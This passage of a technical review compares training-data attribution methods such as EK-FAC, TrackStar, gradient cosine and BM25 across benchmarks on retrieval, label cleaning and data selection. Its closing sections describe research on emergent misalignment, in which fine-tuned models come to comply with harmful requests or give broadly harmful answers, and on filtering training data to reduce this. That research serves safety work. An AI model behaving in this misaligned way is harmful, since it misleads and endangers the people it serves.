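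### What the final checkpoint leaves out

Quirke and colleagues provide a benchmark for comparing all these methods on language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data, and computed the LDS for 50 queries.

| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The entire training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints, with curvature estimated at each | 0.387 |
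| EK-FAC | The final checkpoint, with full-length gradients | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final checkpoint, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

The 95% confidence intervals for EK-FAC and TrackStar are ±0.015, so the difference between the two methods' scores is not due to chance in the retraining. The absolute scores vary between benchmarks. Li and colleagues measured 0.394 for EK-FAC on GPT-2, with different training settings and queries.

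Sums of MAGIC's individual scores predict these retrained models almost perfectly, so neither interactions between samples nor random variation between runs can explain why the other methods predict less well. The library can drop a sample by setting the weight of its loss to zero, which leaves the order of the data and the make-up of the batches unchanged. The diffusion tests had no such control, and there a single retrained model reached 0.503 at best.

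Quirke and colleagues timed gradient cosine but did not include it in this accuracy test. It scored 0.156 in the GPT-2 benchmark on the library's software page. If that benchmark is comparable, gradient cosine is slightly behind TrackStar and about 0.10 behind EK-FAC. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, TRAK scored 0.09 to 0.19 higher than gradient cosine. The leads of EK-FAC and TRAK are large relative to gradient cosine's own score, at about 65% for EK-FAC on GPT-2 and much more for TRAK on CIFAR.

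EK-FAC's apparent gain over gradient cosine is small compared with the 0.73 gap in LDS between EK-FAC and MAGIC. Hong and colleagues found that more exact curvature generally raises the LDS in small networks, and the same might be true of GPT-2. But even a perfect Hessian at the final checkpoint would leave out how the gradients and curvature changed during training. SOURCE accounts for some of these changes by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each. It scored 0.13 higher than EK-FAC, a larger gain than EK-FAC appears to have over gradient cosine.

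## How well the scores find training samples known to teach the answer

Someone who wants to know where a model learned a fact looks at the few training samples with the highest scores, not at scores summed over half the training set. Retrieval tests check those top samples against known sources. When the sources are texts that state a fact, researchers call the task fact tracing.

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2022, on a language model they had fine-tuned on facts it did not already know. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, TracIn did worse than BM25, a search-engine formula from the 1990s that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and doesn't use the model at all.

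Chang and colleagues found much the same at a far larger scale. Using a model with 8 billion parameters, they ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. On average, only 2.5 of those sentences state a given fact. BM25 found them more reliably than TrackStar did. However, training the model for one more step on TrackStar's top results raised the probability of the right answer more than training it on BM25's did. TrackStar also did better on both measures than versions that left out some of its corrections.

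TRAK did far worse. Chang and colleagues measured its mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of $1/r$ over the queries, where $r$ is the rank of the first true source. TRAK scored 0.401 with only 300 wrong candidates per query, as in earlier studies, but 0.001 when the search covered all 19.6 million sentences. TRAK corrects for curvature, so correcting for curvature is not enough to make a method work at this scale. Chang and colleagues attribute most of the failure to the lack of normalisation and to the function that TRAK differentiates, which it corrects once per text instead of once per token.

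The ranking of methods also depends on the benchmark. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that BM25 beats influence functions on some fact-tracing benchmarks but trails them on *DATE-LM* (2025), which covers fact tracing, data selection and the filtering of toxic text. *DATE-LM* includes steps meant to reduce the advantage that shared wording gives to methods like BM25. No method did best on all its tasks, and simple baselines that don't trace influence were sometimes good enough. These benchmarks differ in their models, texts and queries, so comparing them can't show what curvature contributes.

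### Changing only the curvature

Sindlinger and colleagues varied only the curvature estimate between gradient cosine, TrackStar and K-FAC. With all three, they compressed the gradient of every weight matrix to 64 by 64 numbers. They trained models of the GPT-2 type, with 125 or 356 million parameters, on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained a second model on the same text without the sentences that contain the pattern. The test sentences come in pairs, one correct and one incorrect:

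- Reflexive pronouns: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- Negative polarity items, which are words that need a negation or something similar: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
- Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- Word order in questions: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"

The queries were the pairs that the full model got right and the second model did not. For each one, the researchers ranked five million training sentences by the difference between their scores for the correct sentence, $s^+$, and the incorrect one, $s^-$. With $\tilde g$ for a whitened gradient, this difference is

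$$\left(\frac{\tilde g_{s^+}}{\|\tilde g_{s^+}\|}-\frac{\tilde g_{s^-}}{\|\tilde g_{s^-}\|}\right)\cdot\frac{\tilde g_z}{\|\tilde g_z\|}$$

The subtraction removes most of what the two sentences share, such as the boy and the injury, and leaves mainly the direction that separates "himself" from "herself". The table lists precision@10 for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Pattern | Queries | Gradient cosine | TrackStar | K-FAC |
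|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Word order in questions | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC did best on all four patterns, averaging 54%, while gradient cosine and TrackStar both averaged about 40%. Gradient cosine did much better than TrackStar on word order in questions, although Sindlinger and colleagues describe it as consistently the weakest method. So K-FAC's estimate of the curvature helped with grammar, but TrackStar's gave no overall gain.

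TrackStar's low score on questions may come from the way it reduces the weight of directions that many queries share. All the queries for a pattern test the same construction, so the shared directions may include the one that represents that construction.

Gradient cosine also failed a much easier check on two patterns. The check requires only that the score difference be larger on average for sentences with the pattern than for other sentences. Most combinations of pattern, method and amount of training text passed. The exceptions were gradient cosine on negative polarity items, and both gradient cosine and K-FAC on reflexive pronouns.

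BM25 had a precision of 100% on reflexive pronouns and matched the best gradient method on questions, but it did worse than that method on the other two patterns. The two sentences in a reflexive pair differ only in the pronoun, so BM25 searches for that word. The researchers had used the same kind of word match to decide which training sentences contain the pattern, which makes the perfect score less impressive than it looks.

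Users seldom have an incorrect sentence to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for quantifiers and questions, but much worse results for reflexives and negative polarity items. For reflexives and questions, the scores also found sentences with the pattern almost as often when the model had not learned the pair from them, so some of the precision on those patterns may reflect similar sentence structure rather than influence.

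### Facts about the world

To test factual knowledge, Sindlinger and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different phrasings. Because their main corpus contained few of these facts, they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

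Precision was lower than for most of the grammatical patterns. TrackStar did best, with a precision@10 of 35% on the main corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. K-FAC was close behind, and gradient cosine was last. BM25 did worse than the best gradient method here, mainly because of the subtraction. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 ranks any sentence that mentions France about as high as one that mentions both Paris and France. It did much better when it ranked by the correct sentence alone.

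Only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model contained both entities, while 66% contained just one. About 22% were the very short, verbless sentences that normalisation favours, and most of these mentioned a correct entity.

The fact results are also noisier than the grammar results. On Wikipedia, the queries were the 261 facts that only the full model answered correctly, but another 158 were answered correctly only by the second model, although it had seen fewer relevant sentences. For quantifiers after "there", the corresponding counts were 69 and 1. Removing sentences about one city can make the model less likely to give that city as a wrong answer to questions about other countries. If such changes go in both directions, the second model probably got some of the 261 facts wrong for reasons unrelated to their own sources, and no method could have found the cause among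 those sources.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and their models are small by current standards. Their filter for question word order was also inaccurate. In a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences it selected had the pattern, and it missed 38% of the sentences that had it. They tested all three methods on the same models and labels, so these problems affect the size of the scores more than the comparison between methods.

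### Invented facts

Yu and colleagues taught a model made-up facts, because a model can learn a real fact from many places, including sentences that a filter misses. For their benchmark, CATT, they used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. In one task, the model learns functions that each always return the same value. Each function name and value is a new token, and the training documents describe the function in different styles, such as a tutorial or a set of software tests. The query is a request for the function's output on a number that appears in none of the documents. In another task, the model learns rules for sorting objects into two queues. For example, suitcases with a red strap might go to Birch and those without one to Cedar, whatever their other properties.

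The researchers varied the number of documents per fact, $N$, from 1 to 50. In some versions of the function task, they also added one distractor for every real document. A distractor is a single line with the same wording as the query and the same answer, but about a different function. The table shows recall@N with 50 facts. Its last two columns are averages over different values of $N$.

| Method | Functions, 1 document each | Functions, 50 documents each | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
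|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Random order | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With one document per function, the gradient dot product and gradient cosine did no better than chance, while EK-FAC and TRAK found most of the sources. EK-FAC and TRAK both did worse with more documents per function, and distractors reduced the performance of every gradient method to near zero.

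BM25's near-perfect scores reflect the design of the benchmark. The query contains a function name that appears only in that function's documents, or property words that only one sorting rule uses. BM25 would lose this advantage if the sources used different words from the query. Still, its success shows that the documents contain a clear link to the query, which the gradient methods mostly missed.

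### Why confident predictions disappear from the gradient

Yu and colleagues traced much of this failure to the loss. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla(-\log p)=-\frac{\nabla p}{p}$$

They compared it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gradient of this function is

$$\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)=-\frac{\nabla p}{p}-\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

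The cross-entropy gradient is therefore $1-p$ times the negative log-odds gradient. Both point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of the token.

This causes trouble when the model gives a high probability to the token that states the fact. Suppose the dot product with the query's gradient is 10 for the answer token's log-odds gradient and 0.1 for a filler word's. If the model gives the answer token a probability of 0.999 and the filler word a probability of 0.5, their contributions to the cross-entropy score are 0.01 and 0.05, so the filler word counts five times as much as the answer token.

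Dividing by the gradient norm doesn't help, because a document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, each with its own factor $1-p$, and normalisation can cancel only a factor that all the tokens share. So gradient cosine did as badly as the dot product on the function task. Using the log-odds gradient raised gradient cosine's average recall on that task from 0.08 to 0.99.

An inverse Hessian can undo some of the shrinkage, which may be why EK-FAC held up better. Consider a direction in which only one training token has any gradient. With the token's actual label, as in this experiment, the estimated curvature there is proportional to $(1-p)^2$. The token's gradient is proportional to $1-p$, so its undamped influence score is proportional to

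$$\frac{1-p}{(1-p)^2}=\frac{1}{1-p}$$

In this simple case, greater confidence raises the score instead of lowering it. EK-FAC used almost no damping here, so the effect could be strong. In real documents, many tokens share each direction and the correction is only partial.

### Scoring only the best tokens

Yu and colleagues also changed how token scores are combined into a document score. Without normalisation, the document score is the average of $g_q^\top H^{-1}g_t$ over the document's tokens, where $g_t$ is the gradient from token $t$ and $H$ may be the identity. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, so averaging over all the tokens dilutes their contribution. Top-token scoring averages only the ten highest token scores. Yu and colleagues did not compute top-token scores for gradient cosine.

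The table shows how each change affects recall, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact. The query's loss doesn't affect recall here because, with a one-token answer, the factor $1-p$ is the same for every training document.

| Task and method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top 10 | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
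| Functions, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With distractors, dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| With distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Sorting rules, dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Sorting rules, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

In one model trained with distractors and 50 documents per function, the dot product's recall was 0.01. Recall rose to 0.30 with top-token scoring alone, 0.35 with the log-odds gradient alone, and 1.00 with both.

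On the function task, changing the loss to the log-odds helped the dot product more than adding EK-FAC's curvature did. The curvature raised recall from 0.07 to 0.59, while the log-odds gradient raised it to 0.99, which left almost no room for the curvature to improve it. On the harder sorting rules, the two changes helped about equally, and using both gave the best result.

Whether curvature helps depends on how well a method estimates it, and curvature estimated from compressed gradients was less useful. With log-odds and top-token scoring, LoGRA's average recall with distractors was 0.74, compared with 0.93 for the plain dot product of the same compressed gradients. On the sorting rules, the two were close, at 0.18 for LoGRA and 0.16 for the dot product.

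Distractors lower recall partly because they are short. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a real document about 240, so averaging over tokens divides the real document's evidence by a number 20 times as large. When Yu and colleagues summed the tokens' log-odds scores instead of averaging them, the dot product's recall rose from 0.05 to 0.85 and EK-FAC's from 0.18 to 0.99. Gradient cosine is the same either way, and its recall with distractors was 0.44 even with the log-odds gradient.

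The benchmark probably overstates the benefit of changing the loss. The models trained for 4 to 200 passes over the same documents and nearly memorised them. In the distractor task, $1-p$ averaged below 0.01 for the real documents and nearly 0.2 for the distractors, so cross-entropy favoured the distractors by a factor of about 20. In pretraining, a model usually trains on a text only once or a few times and its predictions for most tokens remain uncertain, so $1-p$ varies less.

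### Removing the top-ranked samples

The influence function's derivation uses the gradient of the training loss, and the log-odds is a different function. Switching to the log-odds could improve retrieval without improving predictions of the effect of removing the samples. Yu and colleagues checked this by retraining on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark that Akyürek and colleagues introduced.

They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on 1.56 million examples made from Wikipedia sentences, then chose 50 facts that it had learned during fine-tuning. The benchmark labels 11,522 training examples as sources of these facts. For each method, they removed the same number of top-ranked examples, taking from each fact's ranking in turn, and retrained the model with eight random seeds. Models retrained without any removals got 86% of the facts right on average. The table shows how many percentage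 points accuracy fell from this baseline, with standard errors of 2 to 5 points.

| Examples removed | Fall in accuracy | Share of labelled sources removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 7 | 8% |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds | 22 | 17% |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds and top 10 | 23 | 18% |
| TRAK | 8 | 13% |
| TRAK, log-odds | 40 | 24% |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 44 | 27% |
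| EK-FAC, log-odds and top 10 | 46 | 28% |
| BM25 | 15 | 76% |
| All labelled sources | 9 | 100% |

The log-odds gradient improved every method. One likely reason is that a token's cross-entropy gradient has almost vanished by the final checkpoint, even though early training steps on that token may have taught the model the fact. The log-odds gradient restores its size. TRAK gained the most, and its only change was dropping the factor $1-p$, which it applies once per document. Top-token scoring made little difference here.

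Accounting for curvature improved the scores in this test even more than changing the loss did. Replacing the dot product with EK-FAC added 23 points with the original loss and 22 with the log-odds, while switching from the original loss to the log-odds added about 15 points to each method. Fixing the loss therefore doesn't make up for ignoring the curvature, at least when the aim is to find samples whose removal matters. The test did not include gradient cosine, so it doesn't measure the effect of normalisation.

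### The same results for every query

A score can also fail by returning almost the same samples for every query. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, measured this in models that generate music. For every pair of queries, they computed the correlation between the two sets of scores for the training segments, then averaged the absolute values. An average near 1 means the query hardly affects the ranking.

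They first checked this measure on a model of piano music for which a published benchmark provides the LDS. In this table, the TRAK scores are averaged over ten trained models.

| Method | LDS | Average correlation between queries |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.318 | 0.022 |
| TracIn | 0.149 | 0.106 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.112 | 0.123 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.089 | 0.129 |

Methods whose scores depended more on the query predicted retraining better, although four methods on one model are weak evidence of a general rule. Gradient cosine and the dot product had nearly the same correlation between scores for different queries, so normalisation made little difference to this dependence.

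The problem was much worse on a larger model that generates audio in three stages. At the middle stage, gradient cosine's scores for different queries had an average correlation of 0.997, and it gave nearly the same score to every training segment. A very large component shared by all the gradients at that stage would explain this. An inverse Hessian should shrink such a component, and with LoGRA the correlation was only 0.049. With TRAK, however, it was 0.991, so using a curvature estimate again did not reliably fix the problem.

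Without retraining or knowing any true sources, a user can check whether two unrelated queries return the same top samples. If they do, those samples are unlikely to explain either query. A method can pass this check, however, by returning a different set of wrong samples for each query.

### Stated facts and influential samples

Fact-tracing tests assume that the samples that state a fact taught it to the model. Yu and colleagues' retraining results cast doubt on this. Removing every labelled source of the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing the samples ranked highest by EK-FAC with log-odds and top-token scoring lowered it by 46 points, though they included only 28% of those sources. This ranking would score poorly compared with BM25's on the usual retrieval measure, but removing its top results had three times the effect of removing BM25's.

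Sindlinger and colleagues saw something similar when they removed the sentences that mention both entities of a fact, along with many that mention only one. The model trained without those sentences still got right 398 of the 659 facts that the Wikipedia model had learned. Their filter worked on single sentences, so it would miss a passage that names a person in one sentence and gives "her" birthplace in the next. A model can also guess from indirect clues, such as which answers are common for a type of question. Chang and colleagues found that many of TrackStar's top results supplied such clues without stating the fact.

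Some of the influence these scores detect is not specific to the fact in question. When Yu and colleagues removed EK-FAC's top results under the log-odds, accuracy on other facts with the same relations also fell by about 15 points. Removing the labelled sources lowered it by only about 1 point. The examples EK-FAC found seem to have taught the model partly how to answer a type of question, such as that the answer should be a country. They are of little use for finding where a particular claim came from, and BM25 is better for that.

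Some retrieval failures are real errors, as the invented-function task shows. Only the documents describing a function could have taught the model the answer. If 50 documents describe the same function, a low score for each is defensible, because removing one may change nothing. But even when only one document described the function, the gradient dot product and gradient cosine ranked it first for only 1% of the queries, compared with 70% for EK-FAC.

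## How well the scores work for cleaning and selecting training data

Someone who cleans a training set wants to find the samples that make the model worse overall. This demands less of a score than tracing a single prediction, because the query is an average over many predictions and the user removes hundreds or thousands of samples at once. For $m$ queries, the influence score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}g_{q_j}^\top H^{-1}g_z=\bar g_q^\top H^{-1}g_z$$

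where $\bar g_q$ is the average of the queries' gradients. Whatever is peculiar to one query, such as its wording, mostly cancels in the average, and what the queries have in common remains.

Errors in individual scores also matter less when the user removes a large group. Suppose the scores and the true effects are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5. The 20% of samples with the highest scores then exceed the average effect by half as much as the 20% with the highest true effects. But in a training set of one million, the sample with the highest score has only about a 2% chance of being among the true top ten. The same score can therefore be good enough for filtering but almost useless for finding the sources of a prediction.

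The sign of the score may be enough to find wrong labels. In a two-class logistic regression with labels $y=\pm1$, a sample with input $x$ whose label gets a probability of $p$ has the gradient $-(1-p)\,y\,x$. Flipping the label without changing the model turns the gradient into $p\,y\,x$, which points the opposite way and is much longer if the model was confident of the original label. A small positive score thus becomes a large negative one, with or without the inverse Hessian. The signal weakens if the model memorises the wrong label, because the gradient then shrinks towards zero.

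### Finding wrong labels

Yang and colleagues make the strongest claims for the dot product in this setting, arguing that it can outperform methods that approximate the inverse Hessian. In their easy case, logistic regression on two clusters, the dot product and influence scores agreed almost perfectly. They also trained a small network on 200 points in two interlocking crescents, with the labels of 20 points flipped. The dot product clearly separated the flipped points from the rest, while the influence scores mixed the two groups.

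Yang and colleagues attribute this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian. If so, the dot product beat only a poor estimate of the influence function. The network had only about 1,200 parameters, so its full Hessian would take up less than 6 MB, and a comparison with an exact, damped Gauss-Newton inverse would have been easy.

Yang and colleagues' main test used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which contain the same photographs as the standard CIFAR datasets but with labels from paid annotators, including their mistakes. CIFAR-10N comes in three versions, with 9%, 17% and 40% of the labels wrong. They fine-tuned ResNet-34, an image classifier, on each dataset, removed the 5% of images with the most harmful scores and retrained the model five times. The table shows the average accuracy in percent.

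| Score | CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 17% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100N | Animal-10N | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 91.62 | 90.25 | 85.66 | 56.41 | 80.54 | 80.90 |
| Dot product | 92.42 | 90.82 | 86.31 | 60.59 | 81.19 | 82.27 |
| LiSSA | 92.13 | 90.98 | 85.97 | 59.24 | 81.93 | 82.05 |
| DataInf | 91.88 | 90.79 | 86.22 | 58.40 | 81.60 | 81.78 |
| EK-FAC | 91.76 | 90.47 | 83.25 | 59.91 | 80.89 | 81.26 |
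| Squared gradient length | 92.03 | 90.43 | 86.00 | 61.99 | 81.82 | 82.45 |
| Dot product, five networks | 92.26 | 91.28 | 86.50 | 62.25 | 82.35 | 82.93 |

The dot product beat EK-FAC on all five datasets. It beat LiSSA on three and lost on two, with an average lead of 0.22 percentage points. Gains on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N were small for every method, partly because deleting 5% of the images can remove at most an eighth of the wrong labels.

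The last row shows an extension that the identity substitution makes practical. Yang and colleagues made five slightly different copies of the trained network by randomly setting at most 1% of its parameters to zero, then averaged the dot products from all five. This raised the dot product's average by 0.66 points, three times its original lead over LiSSA. They did not do the same for LiSSA or EK-FAC, which would have required a new inverse for each copy.

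The dot product's bigger advantage was speed. It was more than 100 times as fast as LiSSA, EK-FAC and DataInf, and over 800 times as fast as EK-FAC on Animal-10N. There was only a single averaged query, so a method that spends hours preparing its curvature estimate could not spread that time over many queries.

### Gradient length without a query

The most revealing row in the table is the squared gradient length. This score, which Yang and colleagues list as Self-TracIn, replaces the query's gradient with the sample's own:

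$$g_z^\top g_z=\|g_z\|^2$$

Gradient length uses no query, so it can't attribute any particular prediction, yet its average accuracy was slightly higher than the dot product's. The dot product did better by 0.3 to 0.4 points on each version of CIFAR-10N, and gradient length did better on the other two datasets. A good result at finding mislabelled samples is therefore weak evidence that a score traces predictions to their causes, because it may only show that mislabelled samples have long gradients.

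Gradient cosine loses this signal because the cosine of a gradient with itself is always 1, so every sample would get the same score. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that gradient cosine was worse at detecting wrong labels than scores that keep the gradient's length.

Methods that predict retraining well don't necessarily do well here either. SOURCE had a much higher LDS than EK-FAC on GPT-2, but its average accuracy in this test was slightly lower, at 81.06%. TracIn did even worse. Removing the images it selected lowered accuracy on four of the five datasets, which Yang and colleagues take as support for using only the final model. However, their version weighted every checkpoint equally, while the original method weights each one by its step size, so the poor result may be due more to that change than to the use of checkpoints.

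### Testing the explanation

Yang and colleagues argue that the dot product works because training samples whose gradients resemble the validation gradient usually reduce the validation loss. This is essentially the single-step derivation, which needs no claim about the Hessian. They also argue that the inverse Hessian of a deep network is hard to estimate without heavy damping. That is a reason to distrust poor estimates of the inverse, but it doesn't show that a good estimate would perform worse than the dot product.

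Their experiments with logistic regression can separate the two arguments, because the inverse Hessian is easy to compute for a convex model. They simulated an attacker who changes between 5% and 25% of the test inputs to cause misclassification. The attack lowered average accuracy on three datasets from 79.7% to 70.8%. As a defence, they scored each training sample by its effect on the loss for similarly altered validation inputs, flipped the labels of the most harmful samples and retrained.

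Average accuracy recovered to 78.4% with both the dot product and DataInf and 78.3% with EK-FAC, but only to 76.0% with LiSSA. On a dataset of celebrity face attributes, the LiSSA defence reduced accuracy to 68.7%, from 75.3% without a defence. The model had only 39 input features, so its exact Hessian has about 40 rows and a laptop can invert it almost instantly. LiSSA's failure on such a small problem suggests that the solver's settings were bad. The dot product's near-tie with DataInf and EK-FAC is therefore better evidence for it than its lead over LiSSA, at least in small linear models.

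An averaged query can be something other than a loss. Yang and colleagues also scored samples by their effect on fairness, using the gradient of a measure of how much a classifier's predictions depend on a sensitive attribute such as gender. They ranked the training samples for the language model RoBERTa on accuracy and fairness together, removed the worst 5% and fine-tuned the model on the rest.

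Averaged dot products improved both fairness and accuracy on all three language tasks. LiSSA improved fairness but lowered accuracy on one task and did the reverse on another. These differences are hard to judge on the smallest task because it had about 140 test examples, so a single answer changed accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

### Choosing fine-tuning data with LESS

Xia, Malladi and colleagues introduced LESS in 2024 to pick, from a large collection of instructions and answers, the samples that would most help a language model with a particular task. It first trains LoRA adapters briefly on part of the collection and saves several checkpoints. At each checkpoint it computes the adapter gradients, compresses them with a random projection, and compares the training samples with the average gradient of a few examples of the task. The basic score is

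$$\sum_i\eta_i\cos\big(\bar g_q(\theta_i),\,\Gamma_z(\theta_i)\big)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the step size at checkpoint $i$ and $\Gamma_z$ is the step that the Adam optimiser would take on sample $z$, with the sign reversed. If we ignore momentum, Adam divides each entry of the gradient by $\sqrt{v_k}$, where $v_k$ is a running average of that entry's square.

LESS therefore differs from a pure identity substitution, because dividing by $\sqrt{v_k}$ crudely corrects for curvature. The averages $v_k$ are roughly proportional to the diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix. The correction ignores all correlations between parameters, and it uses the square root where the influence function would use the full value. LESS scales only the training gradient, because the scaling is meant to describe a training step rather than the effect of removing a sample.

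This partial correction doesn't always bring the ranking closer to the influence function's. In the earlier two-parameter example, the query's gradient is $(3,1)$, sample A's is $(3,0)$, and the curvatures are 100 and 1. A new sample D has the gradient $(3,2)$. The plain cosines are 0.95 for A and 0.96 for D. If $v$ is proportional to the curvature, Adam's scaling shrinks the first entry of each training gradient tenfold relative to the second, which leaves A's cosine at 0.95 but lowers D's to 0.45. The scaling therefore ranks A above D, while the influence function ranks D far ahead, at 2.09 against 0.09.

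LESS was an early success for gradient-based selection. Xia and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the 5% of the data it selected often gave better results on the target task than fine-tuning on all of the data. Cosines of adapter gradients therefore contain useful information about groups of samples, but this comparison doesn't show how much a better estimate of curvature would have helped.

Scores that need no gradients did better in a later comparison. *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. During training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the model had learned to comply with some harmful requests that it previously refused. The researchers represented each pair by a difference between the model's internal activations, and ranked the pairs by the cosine between this vector and a similar vector for the harmful behaviour.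 Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* appears to describe the same project. In that work, the researchers removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, or swapped the preferred and rejected answers in them, and then retrained the model.

Removal reduced the harmful behaviour by 63% and swapping reduced it by 78%. The activation method also did better than a gradient baseline based on Xia and colleagues' work, but this comparison doesn't show whether a gradient method with a fuller curvature correction would have done as well.

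### Tracing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment suits these scores because the query is a broad pattern of harmful behaviour after narrow fine-tuning. There is no single correct answer whose loss could serve as the query. One solution is to sample several answers to each test question, have another language model grade them, and combine the gradients of their losses:

$$g_q=\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)\,g_{a_i}$$

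Here $s_i$ is the grade of answer $a_i$, and $\bar s$ is the average grade for that question. Aligned answers get positive weights and misaligned ones get negative weights, so a training sample that encourages misalignment tends to get a negative score. Features that all the answers share, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancel out. Subtracting an incorrect sentence served the same purpose in Sindlinger and colleagues' grammar tests.

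Jaburi and colleagues used this kind of query in *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (2025). According to Quirke and colleagues, removing the training samples scored as most harmful reduced emergent misalignment about as much as filtering with WildGuard, and sometimes more.

Paulo and colleagues then directly compared EK-FAC with gradient cosine at the last checkpoint. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with LoRA on bad advice about cars, careers or education, using 5,900 samples for each subject. To measure misalignment, they asked each model 44 questions, sampled ten answers to each and had Qwen 3 32B grade them. Every filtering result is an average over 12 training runs, with four random initialisations and three data orders.

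The gap in misalignment between removing the least and the most influential fifth of the data was only slightly larger with EK-FAC than with gradient cosine. Both methods produced larger gaps than WildGuard on all three subjects. For career advice, removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful had no significant effect on misalignment, and removing the fifth it rated least harmful raised the misaligned share only from about 45% to 47%.

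This is some of the best evidence for using gradient cosine to select data, though it doesn't isolate the effect of curvature. Ordinary EK-FAC scores include curvature but aren't normalised, so the gap could be small because the benefit of curvature was offset by the lack of normalisation. The short training run probably also helped gradient cosine. One pass over 5,900 samples in batches of 16 is about 370 steps, and replacing the Hessian with the identity works better when the parameters have less time to move along flat directions.

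Gradient length alone can find wrong labels, but it isn't enough for this task. Paulo and colleagues also ranked the samples by training loss and by text length, and removing samples by either ranking had little effect on misalignment. The harmful samples all contain bad advice, so to distinguish between them, the score has to be based on something other than how poorly the model fits them.

The scores were informative across the whole ranking. Paulo and colleagues divided the samples into tenths by score and trained a separate model on each. Compared with a random tenth, training on the most influential tenth raised the misaligned share by about 20 percentage points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about as much. Computing the query from half of the 44 questions gave similar results on all 44, which supports the idea that averaging makes the choice of queries less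 important.

Some of this effect came from differences in how well the models learned the narrow task. When models were trained on only the least influential fifth, the share of bad answers within the original subject fell from about 95% to just under 80%. Training on the low-scoring samples therefore led to less bad advice within that subject, as well as less misalignment elsewhere. The advice in these samples was often just weak, such as recommending a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. One of the highest-scoring samples advised a person with a career gap to claim they had been working undercover for an intelligence agency.

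Paulo and colleagues then used gradient cosine alone on ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families, because it was much faster than EK-FAC. In every model, removing the most influential fifth led to less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. Filtering a model's data generally worked less well with another model's scores than with its own. This suggests that the scores depend on the model being trained and not only on how bad the advice sounds.

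### Replacing example answers with a concept

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) represents a behaviour by a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as evil or sycophancy, instead of averaging over many answers. If $v$ is that direction and $a(x)$ is the vector of activations at one layer, the gradient of $v^\top a(x_q)$ replaces the query's gradient in the influence formula, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

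Concept Influence was tested on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which were fine-tuned on four datasets, each an equal mix of good and bad samples. The bad samples contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to maths problems. The samples were ranked, different fractions were removed, and the models were retrained. A language model then graded how evil or sycophantic their answers were. Concept Influence separated good and bad samples better than ordinary influence functions did, and filtering by its scores changed the models' behaviour more. Training on the whole insecure-code dataset raised the evil score to only about 1 out of 100, but training on a small part selected using the rankings gave a score about ten times as high.

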